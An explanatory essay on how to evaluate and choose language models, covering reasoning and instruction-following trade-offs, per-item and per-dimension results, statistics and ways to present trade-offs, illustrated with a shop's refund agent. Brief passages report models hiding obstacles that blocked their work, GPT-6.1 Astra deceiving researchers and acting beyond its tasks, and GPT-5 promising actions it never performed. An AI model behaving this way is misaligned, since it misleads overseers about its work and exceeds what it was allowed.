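If reasoning training weakens instruction following because the reward leaves some requirements unscored, rewarding both skills should reduce the conflict. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this by combining about 6,400 mathematics and science problems with instructions that had one to five constraints. Training rewarded correct answers to the problems and, for the instructions, the share of constraints met.

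A program checked constraints such as JSON format. For constraints such as imitating an author's style, the researchers trained a small scoring model without human labels or a stronger model. They had the original model respond to an instruction with and without a constraint, then labelled the first response as compliant and the second as non-compliant. Some of these labels must be wrong, because a model can ignore a constraint or satisfy it by accident, but they mostly agreed with human judgements.

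A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained this way improved from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval, and its average on six tests of general ability stayed at 52.0%. A gain in logic helped offset drops on two sets of competition problems, from 51.2% to 49.9% and from 38.7% to 36.0%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on reasoning and then applying the combined training raised its scores from 73.9% to 83.9% on IFEval and from 32.8% to 35.3% on the general tests. These results are good evidence that the trade-off is avoidable, at least for small models that still have much to learn.

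Developers now give instruction following its own stage of reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* puts this stage first and reports 83.1% on IFBench. It relies on later stages to repair any damage to the qualities people prefer in a response. *Rufus-Air* (2026) puts it after reinforcement learning on programming. Each request has two to six constraints, and a program checks each constraint. Such stages may explain why the losses researchers found in 2025 don't appear consistently in newer models, but neither paper isolates the effect of the order of the stages.

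### A comparison of finished models at work

*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) compared 13 finished models and settings on 600 business queries. Each model played one of five support agents, with rules on scope, tone, length and format, and had to answer from supplied documents. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the violations.

| Model | Reasoning | Rule violations | Correct answers |
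|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | Yes | 660 | 88% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 700 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 731 | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 782 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,061 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 1,077 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 1,094 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 1,202 | 81% |

GPT-5, a reasoning model, had the fewest violations and tied for the highest accuracy, so a finished product can combine strong reasoning with good compliance. The table can't show that reasoning caused this result, because the models differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, had far more violations than two models that don't reason. Only the two Gemini 2.5 Flash rows compare the same model with and without reasoning, and reasoning reduced its violations by 9%.

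Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which makes its third place less certain but can't easily explain GPT-5's lead over it. All the main models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer now. The gap between the two scores is more informative. GPT-4.1 mini answered as many queries correctly as Claude Sonnet 4 but committed 47% more violations, and even GPT-5 averaged more than one violation per query.

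## What results broken down by dimension and by test item show

Evaluators can report three levels of detail below a composite score. Results by dimension give separate scores for skills such as mathematics and instruction following. Results by subgroup divide a single benchmark, for example into easy and hard questions. Results by item show how often a model succeeds on one question or prompt, such as the refund confirmation request that the online shop sends many times a day. Each level can reveal changes that cancel out in the level above, but its scores are based on less data.

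### Similar on most tests, worse on two

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An average over many tests could easily have hidden this problem, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers in a separate section headed "Blocker Deception".

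The omission matters to the shop because software sometimes fails. Suppose the order file is locked when the agent tries to record the reason for a refund. Unless the agent tells the staff, they won't know that the reason is missing and needs to be added later. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. A company that uses the model through other software would have to write and test similar instructions itself.

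Breakdowns by profession can also change a buyer's choice. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. A software company choosing by the overall ranking would have picked a model that was weak in the company's own field.

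A breakdown by dimension can only include dimensions that somebody has tested, so users' complaints may be the first sign of a weakness in the others. For example, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that most feedback on it had been negative, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

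### Whether the label fits the test

A score by dimension is only useful if the label describes what the benchmark measures. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Benchmark Profiling*. For each of ten abilities, they identified the parameters that seemed to matter most, switched them off and measured how much the model's benchmark scores fell. Most of the ten benchmarks they examined depended on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels depended on different mixtures. The study covered only three models, and its method assumes that researchers can trace an ability to particular parameters.

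Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, ran into the same problem while designing a test for Google DeepMind. They had collected 500 trial prompts in broad areas such as visual perception and constraint adherence, but many prompts needed several skills at once. So they defined 23 narrower skills and wrote new questions that each test one.

A low score is hard to interpret when a test measures several skills at once. Results from Jin and colleagues suggest that a poor mathematics score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Anyone planning to rely on a score labelled "instruction following" should first read a few of the prompts and the marking rule.

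### Harmony within a benchmark

A benchmark can also give a misleading picture of the subject in its title, because one topic may supply most of the questions. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed a measure called Harmony, which runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to show how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subgroups. The calculation has four steps:

1. A program sorts the questions into between 2 and 20 subgroups. It puts two questions together if the model's predictions for them are similar.
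2. For each subgroup i, it records the model's accuracy aᵢ and the subgroup's share of all questions, wᵢ. The overall accuracy is μ.
3. It gives each subgroup a weight pᵢ proportional to wᵢ × e^(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), and scales these weights to add up to 1. The value b depends on how widely the accuracies vary. Subgroups far from the overall accuracy get very little weight.
4. With k subgroups, Harmony is H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k. This is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal.

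Applying the formula to four invented results shows what it responds to:

| Subgroup sizes | Subgroup accuracies | Overall accuracy | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 80%, 80%, 80%, 40% | 70% | 0.79 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 0.68 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 90%, 90%, 50%, 50% | 70% | 1 |

The second model has a weak subgroup and the third has none, yet the third gets the lower Harmony because one topic dominates its benchmark. In the last row, Harmony is perfect despite a 40-point gap between the best and worst subgroups, because all four are 20 points from the overall accuracy and so get equal weights. A high Harmony therefore doesn't rule out a serious weakness, and a buyer would learn more from the subgroup accuracies.

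Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology questions outnumbered those on subjects such as physics and geography. The researchers then removed questions that were very similar to others, taking out more where Harmony was low. Accuracy changed significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony but hardly at all on those with high Harmony. The original scores on the low-Harmony benchmarks had therefore depended on which topics had the most questions.

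Harmony tended to rise with model size in Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute's OLMo families but to fall in Qwen and Llama, so larger models did not consistently perform more evenly. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, so it can't show how evenly models handle different kinds of constraint or procedure.

### Fifty attempts at each of 900 items

Companies often have to replace a model because its developer retires it. They may check that the new version has a higher average score and assume it will do their own task at least as well. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested that assumption on three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

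Between July 30 and August 13, 2026, each model answered 900 items, 50 times per item, with all settings kept the same. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and all 300 prompts in IFBench. The models produced 135,000 responses in total. An IFBench response counted as correct only if it passed strict scoring.

Xu and Wu called a change on an item reliable if it met two conditions:

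- The success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points.
- Fisher's exact test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two counts out of 50. The researchers made this test stricter to allow for the number of items they were testing.

For example, a fall from 50 correct answers to 40 would count, because chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 800 comparisons. A fall from 40 to 30 is the same size, but chance would produce it about once in 20, which is too often when there are hundreds of items. Xu and Wu would class that item as inconclusive. They classed an item as practically equivalent if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely within 20 points of no change.

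They also tested the rule itself. For each item they pooled the two models' results, dealt them out at random into two groups of 50 and applied the rule again, repeating this 1,000 times. In at least 95% of the repetitions it found no reliable changes at all, so random variation can hardly explain the real results:

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
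|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

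Every row contains both improvements and declines. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the IFBench average rose by 1.9 points, but performance got reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts and reliably better on 34. Another 74 were inconclusive, so performance may have changed on more prompts. Some changes later reversed. The upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol produced 59 and 60 reliable changes, but comparing GPT-5.4 directly with GPT-5.6 Sol showed only 72.

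This matters more when the work is repetitive. Someone who asks a chatbot for something different every day can reasonably rely on the average, because gains and losses will roughly balance out over many requests. But the shop uses the same prompt for every refund. If that prompt is among the 8.3%, the shop will see at least 20 more failures in every 100 messages, despite the improvements on 34 other prompts.

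These percentages would probably be lower for easier work. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still had mixed success, because an item that every model always gets right can't show an improvement or a decline. In a trial with 30 items from each candidate benchmark, at least one model had a success rate between 10% and 90% on 17 IFBench prompts, compared with 8 IFEval prompts. The study also covers only one developer's models, none of them the newest.

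Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy on SuperGPQA rose by 3.8 points overall. It rose by 8.4 points on questions that the benchmark labels easy, 2.7 on the middle group and only 0.1 on the hard ones. A buyer could not have told from the overall gain that accuracy on the hardest questions had barely changed.

### Where GPT-5.6 Sol lost its points

The IFBench decline from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol almost disappears under loose scoring, which overlooks certain surface formatting.

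| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Loose scoring | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Format failures, out of 15,000 responses | 771 | 1,352 |
| Other wrong responses | 4,528 | 4,534 |

The strict score fell by 3.9 points, but the loose score fell by only 0.04. Format failures rose by 581, while the number of other wrong responses hardly changed. The net decline therefore came from how the model presented its answers, such as adding an introduction or unwanted bold type, and not from a drop in how often it could meet the constraints.

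If GPT-5.6 Sol puts "Here is the message:" above the confirmation, the shop can remove that line with a few lines of code before the customer sees it. A message that is 20 words too long is harder to fix with code. A company whose software reads the model's output directly would still see the whole 3.9-point loss until it changed that software.

The steady loose score is also an average, and Xu and Wu classified individual items by strict scoring only, so some prompts may have improved and others worsened under loose scoring too. Because loose scoring sometimes excuses a real violation, a few of the additional format failures may be more serious than the label suggests.

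### Easy questions, asked again and again

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, tests whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

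The main score applies pass^4 to whole families, so a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four attempts, 16 correct answers in total. Kelly and colleagues also report the share of families that a model can solve at least once. The top five of the 18 models all scored 100% on that measure and between 96% and 98% on a single attempt, but their main scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

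Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on complete families. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), so its failures must cluster in a small number of them. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, completed 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 73.7%, and the weakest model completed 18.6%.

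The stricter score widens the gaps between the leading models more than it changes their order. Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon take the first three places on both measures. Google's flagship ranks below Neon, which might surprise a buyer.

The exam is less informative about the shop's work. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the 136 families include images. Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Only 13 families test constraints, and 8 test whether a model can manipulate symbols strictly by rule. A model could rank low because it miscounts mugs in photographs and still write perfect refund messages, so the shop would need the scores for the text questions alone.

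The selection of questions also exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong in four attempts. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the exam may be slightly harder for newer Google and Anthropic models if they share the older models' weaknesses.

The questions are not trivial for people either. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. At that accuracy, a rater whose mistakes were independent would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Companies handle human error by having people check one another's work, and the exam's results suggest that the best models need similar checks on any job where each mistake is expensive.

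### The price of detail

Smaller groups of items give less certain scores. If a model's accuracy is p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about ±14 points with 30 items and ±4.5 with 300, so ten times as many items reduce it only to about a third. The margin is larger when comparing two models, because both scores are uncertain. If each model answers its own set of 300 items, the margin for the difference is about ±6.4 points. Giving both models the same items usually narrows it, since neither gets an easier set.

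The benchmark by Kan and colleagues has fewer than 19 tasks per field on average. If each task were either passed or failed, the margin of error for a model that passed 80% of them would be about ±18 points. Humanity's First Exam has 13 constraint families, for which the corresponding margin is ±22 points. The 52 prompts in those families carry less information than 52 unrelated prompts would, because variants within a family resemble each other, so the exam's published confidence intervals treat the family as the unit.

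The SuperGPQA results show how small subgroups can mislead. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the four largest changes among 13 subjects were a 27.5-point fall in military science (4 questions) and rises of 24.0 points in law (6 questions), 17.8 in history (16) and 16.6 in education (10). The science score, based on 180 questions, changed by 0.6 points. With only four questions, the fall in military science is weak evidence that GPT's military knowledge declined.

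Fifty attempts at each question accurately show how a model does on those four questions, but not how it would do on others about military science. Suppose an evaluator collects 300 responses from a model that is right 80% of the time. With 300 different items, the margin of error is ±4.5 points. With 30 items and ten attempts at each, it could range from ±4.5 points, if the model has the same chance on every item, to ±14, if it always gets some items right and others wrong. Using more items therefore makes the average more reliable, while repeating a particular prompt helps show whether the model has got worse on it.

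A single attempt per item gives little information about performance on individual prompts. Xu and Wu picked one response at random for each item and model, and none of the 457 reliable changes in their study was statistically detectable from those responses alone. Of the 175 cases in which a right answer became a wrong one, only 87 were reliable declines, and in eight, performance on the item had improved.

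Even the IFBench average was unsteady in that single run, which happened to flatter GPT-5.5:

| Upgrade | Change in one run (points) | Change over 50 runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +7.7 | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −7.3 | −3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.3 | −2.0 |

More detail also means more comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. At the 5% level, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, which lowers that figure, but an evaluator who checks 20 dimensions for a weakness will still often mistake chance variation for one.

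The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons each result has to reach 0.25%. This makes false alarms rare but misses many real changes. Xu and Wu used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% or less of the changes it reports. It sorts the p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce each result, from smallest to largest. With 20 comparisons, the limit is 0.0025 for the smallest p-value and rises by 0.0025 for each one after it, up to 0.05. The procedure finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts that result and all those before it. If the three smallest were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03 and all the others were above 0.05, it would accept two results, whereas an evaluator who made no correction would report three.

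Declines that share a fault are better evidence of a real change than unrelated declines, which chance could plausibly produce across a large number of tests. Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's declines on alignment tests involved the same fault, failing to mention an obstacle. An evaluator who suspects a weakness after looking through many results can test for it again on new items, and then only one comparison needs to reach the 5% level.

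Repeated testing costs money. Xu and Wu's 135,000 responses used about 230 million tokens, including the prompts, whereas one attempt at each item would have used fewer than 5 million. The shop could run its test for much less because it has only one confirmation prompt to check. Fifty attempts each with the old and new models would reveal a large decline, but the shop would also have to vary the order details to be sure that the result holds for other customers.

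## How to present trade-offs to people choosing a model

When an evaluator splits a composite score into dimensions, different models may score highest on different dimensions. How a publisher presents those scores can determine which model a buyer picks.

### What the buyer should decide first

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, includes advice from its French counterpart. Evaluators with limited resources should first identify the decision the test will inform, whom it is for, and which results would change the next step.

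The online shop's owner has to decide whether to let an agent handle refunds and, if so, which model to use. The owner first needs to know which failures are unacceptable. These probably include paying someone who isn't the customer and refunding the wrong amount.

Other failures matter less if something else catches them in time. For example, ordinary software can block a payment until the agent has looked up the delivery date. A model that sometimes skips the check then causes a delay instead of a loss, so the shop doesn't have to reject it.

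The owner also has to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed or a lower price. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) suggests expressing such trade-offs in money, for example by asking how much someone would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. The owner could ask how much the shop would pay per refund to cut a customer's wait from two minutes to half a minute. Researchers could also infer preferences from the models people already use, but the paper points out that usage figures are often private and that people may choose without full information.

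### Scores with intervals

The simplest way to present trade-offs is a table of scores with a margin of error for each. The retail results from Cao and colleagues can serve as an example, although they cover three older models and GPT-5 judged compliance.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 79% (±7) | 61% (±9) | 68% (±9) |
| Runs that comply with the policy | 91% (±5) | 73% (±8) | 50% (±9) |
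| Average seconds per task | 124 | 29 | 29 |

The margins of error are estimates that assume about 115 retail tasks and cautiously treat the four attempts at each task as a single observation. The margin for the difference between Mistral and Kimi is about 12 points on either measure. Mistral's 7-point lead in completed tasks could therefore be due to chance, but Kimi's 23-point lead in compliance is very unlikely to be.

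Two scores can really differ even if their intervals overlap, although readers often assume otherwise. For example, if two scores are 14 points apart and each has a margin of ±8, their intervals overlap, but the margin for their difference is only about ±11, which is less than the 14-point gap.

The intervals can also make the results look more certain than they are, because they account for chance in the selection of tasks but not for mistakes by the judge or differences between the test and the shop's own refunds. The average time can also mislead, because an average of 29 seconds may include a few customers who waited several minutes.

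A table also leaves the reader to combine the rows into an overall judgment. This is manageable with three rows, but with 20, a buyer who already prefers one model can probably find a row that favors it.

### Dropping models that another model beats

A Pareto comparison shortens the list of models without weighting the dimensions. It drops a model only if another is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one.

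All three retail models stay in the comparison because none beats another on every measure. GPT-5 completes the most tasks and complies most often, but it is the slowest. Kimi complies more often than Mistral but completes fewer tasks and is a tenth of a second slower (29.4 seconds to 29.3), a difference that the rounded table doesn't show.

The result depends on which dimensions the evaluator includes:

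| Dimensions compared | Models left |
|---|---|
| Completed tasks and time | GPT-5, Mistral |
| Completed tasks and compliance | GPT-5 |
| Compliance and time | All three |
| All three dimensions | All three |

A publisher who left out compliance would drop Kimi, even though Kimi follows the policy far more often than Mistral. When the comparison covers only compliance and time, Mistral remains an option only because it is a tenth of a second faster. An evaluator can treat such small differences as ties, but then someone has to choose the cutoff.

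Adding dimensions makes the method less useful because it rules out fewer models. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated, on average about three of ten models would remain with two dimensions, about five with three, and nearly all ten with ten. Real scores tend to rise together, so the method usually rules out more models than that.

A model can stay on the list without being good enough. Mistral is still on it, even though it broke the policy in half of its retail runs. A model could stay on the list just because it is the cheapest, even if it is the worst at everything else.

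### Weights that users set

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that ordinary leaderboards ignore the cost of running a model, so a model too large for most people to run could take first place. Since users value accuracy, speed and size differently, no single ranking can suit them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed letting users set a weight for each measure and reordering the leaderboard to match. Ideally, users could also filter out models that don't meet their requirements.

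Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) built Dynaboard, a leaderboard for language tasks that measured accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness to small changes in the text. By default, accuracy had half the weight and the other four measures shared the rest equally. The researchers rejected equal weights because they would favour tiny, fast programs that gave poor answers.

Dynaboard converts gigabytes and seconds into points of accuracy before adding them up. For memory, for instance, it sorts the models by accuracy and divides the difference in memory saved between each neighbouring pair by their difference in accuracy, ignoring the sign. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate. If models use half a gigabyte more memory on average for each extra point of accuracy, saving a gigabyte counts as two points.

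This rate reflects the models on the leaderboard more than the needs of any user, and it can change when someone adds a model. GPT-5 completes 11 points more retail tasks than Mistral and takes about 94 seconds longer, a rate of 8.6 seconds per point. Kimi is next after Mistral and takes almost the same time, so including it adds a ratio close to zero to the average. The average falls to 4.3 seconds per point, and each second saved then counts for twice as many points.

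Changing the weights can greatly change the ranking. On a test of classifying texts as positive or negative, Dynaboard's default weights put FastText, a small and fast older model with 53% accuracy, last of seven. It ranked below even a program that always gave the same answer, which got perfect scores for fairness and robustness because its answers never changed when testers altered the text. When a user split the weight between accuracy, speed and memory, FastText rose to third, above ALBERT, which had 71% accuracy. The second ranking may suit someone who needs a program for a small device, but not someone who needs at least 60% accuracy.

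Each of the three models can come first with the retail figures. The table below scores response time on a scale from 0 for 150 seconds to 100 for an instant response. GPT-5 scores about 17, and the other two score about 81.

| Weights for completion, compliance and time | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | **71.5** | 69.7 | 63.3 |
| One third each | 62.4 | **71.6** | 66.2 |
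| 50%, 10%, 40% | 55.5 | 70.1 | **71.3** |

Buyers seldom know whether to give time 20% or 33% of the weight, so an interface should show how far the weights can move before the leader changes. If completion and compliance have equal weights, GPT-5 leads when time has less than about 22% of the weight, and Kimi leads above that. Mistral overtakes Kimi only if completion has more than about three times the weight of compliance. A shop that cares about its policy can therefore rule out Mistral without choosing exact weights.

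The check should also cover how seconds are converted to scores. If the time score reached 0 at 300 seconds instead of 150, GPT-5's time score would rise to 59 and the others' to 90. With the same equal weights, GPT-5 would then lead Kimi by 76.2 to 74.8.

A buyer can also keep adjusting the weights until a favourite model ranks first. Writing the weights down before looking at the results makes this harder.

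### Minimums first, then a ranking

The shop can instead set thresholds and rank only the models that meet them. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) proposes this for search systems. Leaderboard organisers would set a limit on response time or cost, then rank the systems that meet it by accuracy.

Suppose the shop requires at least 70% compliance and an average time under 60 seconds. GPT-5 is too slow and Mistral breaks the policy too often, so only Kimi remains, the model that completes the fewest tasks. Varying the limits shows how much depends on each:

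| Minimum compliance | First choice under 60 seconds | First choice under 150 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mistral | GPT-5 |
| 70% | Kimi | GPT-5 |
| 75% | None | GPT-5 |
| 95% | None | None |

Kimi is a poor choice even when it is the only model left. At 1,000 refunds a day, it would fail to complete about 390 and would break the policy in about 270 runs. If the shop also required a model to complete at least 65% of tasks, no model under 60 seconds would qualify. A ranking always has a first place, so a buyer who sees only a ranking may never consider rejecting every model. An interface for choosing models should be able to show that no model qualifies.

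The shop should then reconsider its limits, starting with the time limit. Sixty seconds may be reasonable in a live chat, but a customer who asks for a refund by email will hardly notice an extra minute or two. Per 100 refunds, GPT-5 would complete 18 more than Kimi and break the policy in 18 fewer runs, but each refund would take 95 seconds longer. Customers would wait almost nine minutes in total for each violation avoided, a trade-off that an owner can judge more easily than a weight of 22%.

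A pass-or-fail threshold can hide uncertainty in the measurement. Kimi's compliance of 73% has a margin of error of about eight points, so its true rate may be below 70%. A cautious shop could require the lower end of the interval to reach 70%, and Kimi would then fail too. Luck also matters more when a buyer tests many models. If 20 models each complied 65% of the time, two or three of them would probably score at least 70% on 115 tasks by chance. The shop should therefore use new tasks to retest any model that only just passes.

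A threshold also doesn't distinguish between models that meet it. If GPT-5 and Kimi both met the time limit, their compliance rates of 91% and 73% would count as equally good under the compliance threshold alone. The shop might therefore rank the remaining models by how often they complete a task without any violation.

In September 2026, OpenAI applied a minimum standard when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the model as an expected major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive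 researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had given it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

Under a compensatory rule, which lets strengths offset weaknesses, the expected gains could have outweighed these failings. But here the gains made the failings more serious, because people check fewer steps when a model works alone.

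### When a minimum suits better than an average

An average score is reasonable when different tasks need different abilities. Suppose model A scores 90% on one ability and 50% on another, while model B scores 70% on both. If half of a company's tasks need only the first ability and half need only the second, both models will succeed about 70% of the time.

If every task needs both abilities and failures are independent, A will succeed 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5) and B 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Both figures are below the average of 70%, and A trails B because its strength in one ability no longer makes up for its weakness in the other.

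*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in real models. Its benchmark, CrossEval, tests seven abilities, including reasoning, coding and tool use, and seven pairs of them, such as tool use with coding. It has 100 prompts for each ability and each pair. Of 58 scores on paired abilities from 17 models, 38 were lower than the model's score on either ability alone. The other 20 fell between the model's two separate scores, closer to the lower one.

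Zhong and colleagues also used special prompts to improve one ability at a time. Improving the weaker ability raised the paired score substantially, while changing the stronger one often made little difference. This is better evidence than the 58 scores alone, because prompts that combine two abilities may simply be harder than the others. Language models graded the answers, but the pattern held with different graders.

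CrossEval doesn't directly test the shop's problem, because instruction following isn't one of the seven abilities it covers. But a refund also depends on several abilities at once. The agent has to understand the request, follow the policy and report the amount correctly, and the refund goes wrong if it fails at any of these, so the shop should set a minimum for each. A company that wants one model for many unrelated office tasks can rely more on an average, as long as no single failure would be very damaging.

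### Why radar charts can mislead

Publishers often show several dimensions on a radar chart, which has one spoke per dimension and a line joining the scores into a shape. Readers tend to compare the shapes by area, but the area depends on the order of the spokes.

Suppose a radar chart shows a model that scores 90 on three dimensions and 30 on three others. The model's area on the chart is 44% larger if the three high scores are next to each other than if high and low scores alternate. A model that scores 60 on all six has the same average, and its area is between those two. A designer can therefore make either model look better by reordering the dimensions, without changing a score.

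The area of a radar chart exaggerates differences between models. A model that scores 80 on everything has a shape four times as large as one that scores 40 on everything. Margins of error are also hard to draw on a radar chart, and the designer has to reverse the scale for measures such as time, where less is better. A dot plot avoids these problems. It has a row for each dimension, with a dot for each model, a line through each dot to show its margin of error, and a mark for the buyer's minimum.

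### The case for keeping a headline score

A buyer can't compare hundreds of models on ten dimensions. A composite score helps them make a shortlist quickly and, because of the general factor, is also a fair guide to abilities that weren't tested.

A fixed formula for combining scores also limits selective advertising. If publishers offered only separate scores, each developer could promote the one on which its model ranked highest.

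These are good reasons to keep a headline score, if readers can also see the results it combines. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), a pilot report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "measurement trees" for this purpose. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the trees let evaluators examine the details behind a combined result.

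For the shop, the top of such a tree might be the share of refunds completed without a violation. The next level could score completion, compliance and message accuracy separately, with individual checks below. But each level needs a rule for combining the scores beneath it, and an average can hide a weak branch, as it does in a ranking. If a task needs all the branches, the evaluator could use the lowest branch score as the score for the level above, or flag any branch that falls below its minimum.

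### A one-page report

A buyer who has a shortlist needs one page on each model, written for a particular use. This example uses Cao and colleagues' results for Kimi, with margins estimated as before:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Refunds by live chat, in under 60 seconds on average |
| Main finding | Unsuitable for unsupervised refunds: 27% (±8) of tasks completed without a violation |
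| Results by dimension | Tasks completed: 61% (±9)<br>Compliance with policy: 73% (±8)<br>Accurate statements about policy: 80% (±7)<br>Accurate order data: 91% (±5)<br>No violation in four successful attempts: 4% (±4)<br>Average time: 29 seconds |
| Typical failures | Omits required actions (0.67 per run). In the airline tests, 48% of violations were misstatements of policy and 30% were breaches of it. |
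| Untested dimensions | The shop's 30-day limit, its 60-word limit and its own software |
| Test date and settings | Published in 2026. Four attempts per task, with GPT-4.1 as the customer and GPT-5 as the judge. The evaluator should add the date of the runs, the exact model version, the hosting service and the reasoning setting. |
| Local trial | Past refund requests in a copy of the order system, including many late ones |

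Typical failures differ between models and help the shop decide which safeguards to build. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had agreed to it, then never carried it out. Software could catch this by comparing the agent's promises with its log. That safeguard would help little with Kimi, which more often misstates the policy.

The list of untested dimensions stops readers from treating a missing result as a good one. The date and settings matter because a developer may update a model without changing its name, and a different hosting service or reasoning setting can change the scores.

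### How the page compares with official guidance

The most detailed current guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) accepts averages for headline comparisons but calls them "insufficient on their own". It recommends most of what the example contains:

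- a clear purpose, and a statement of what the test leaves out
- separate measurements for the components of an ability
- confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty
- the model version, provider and settings
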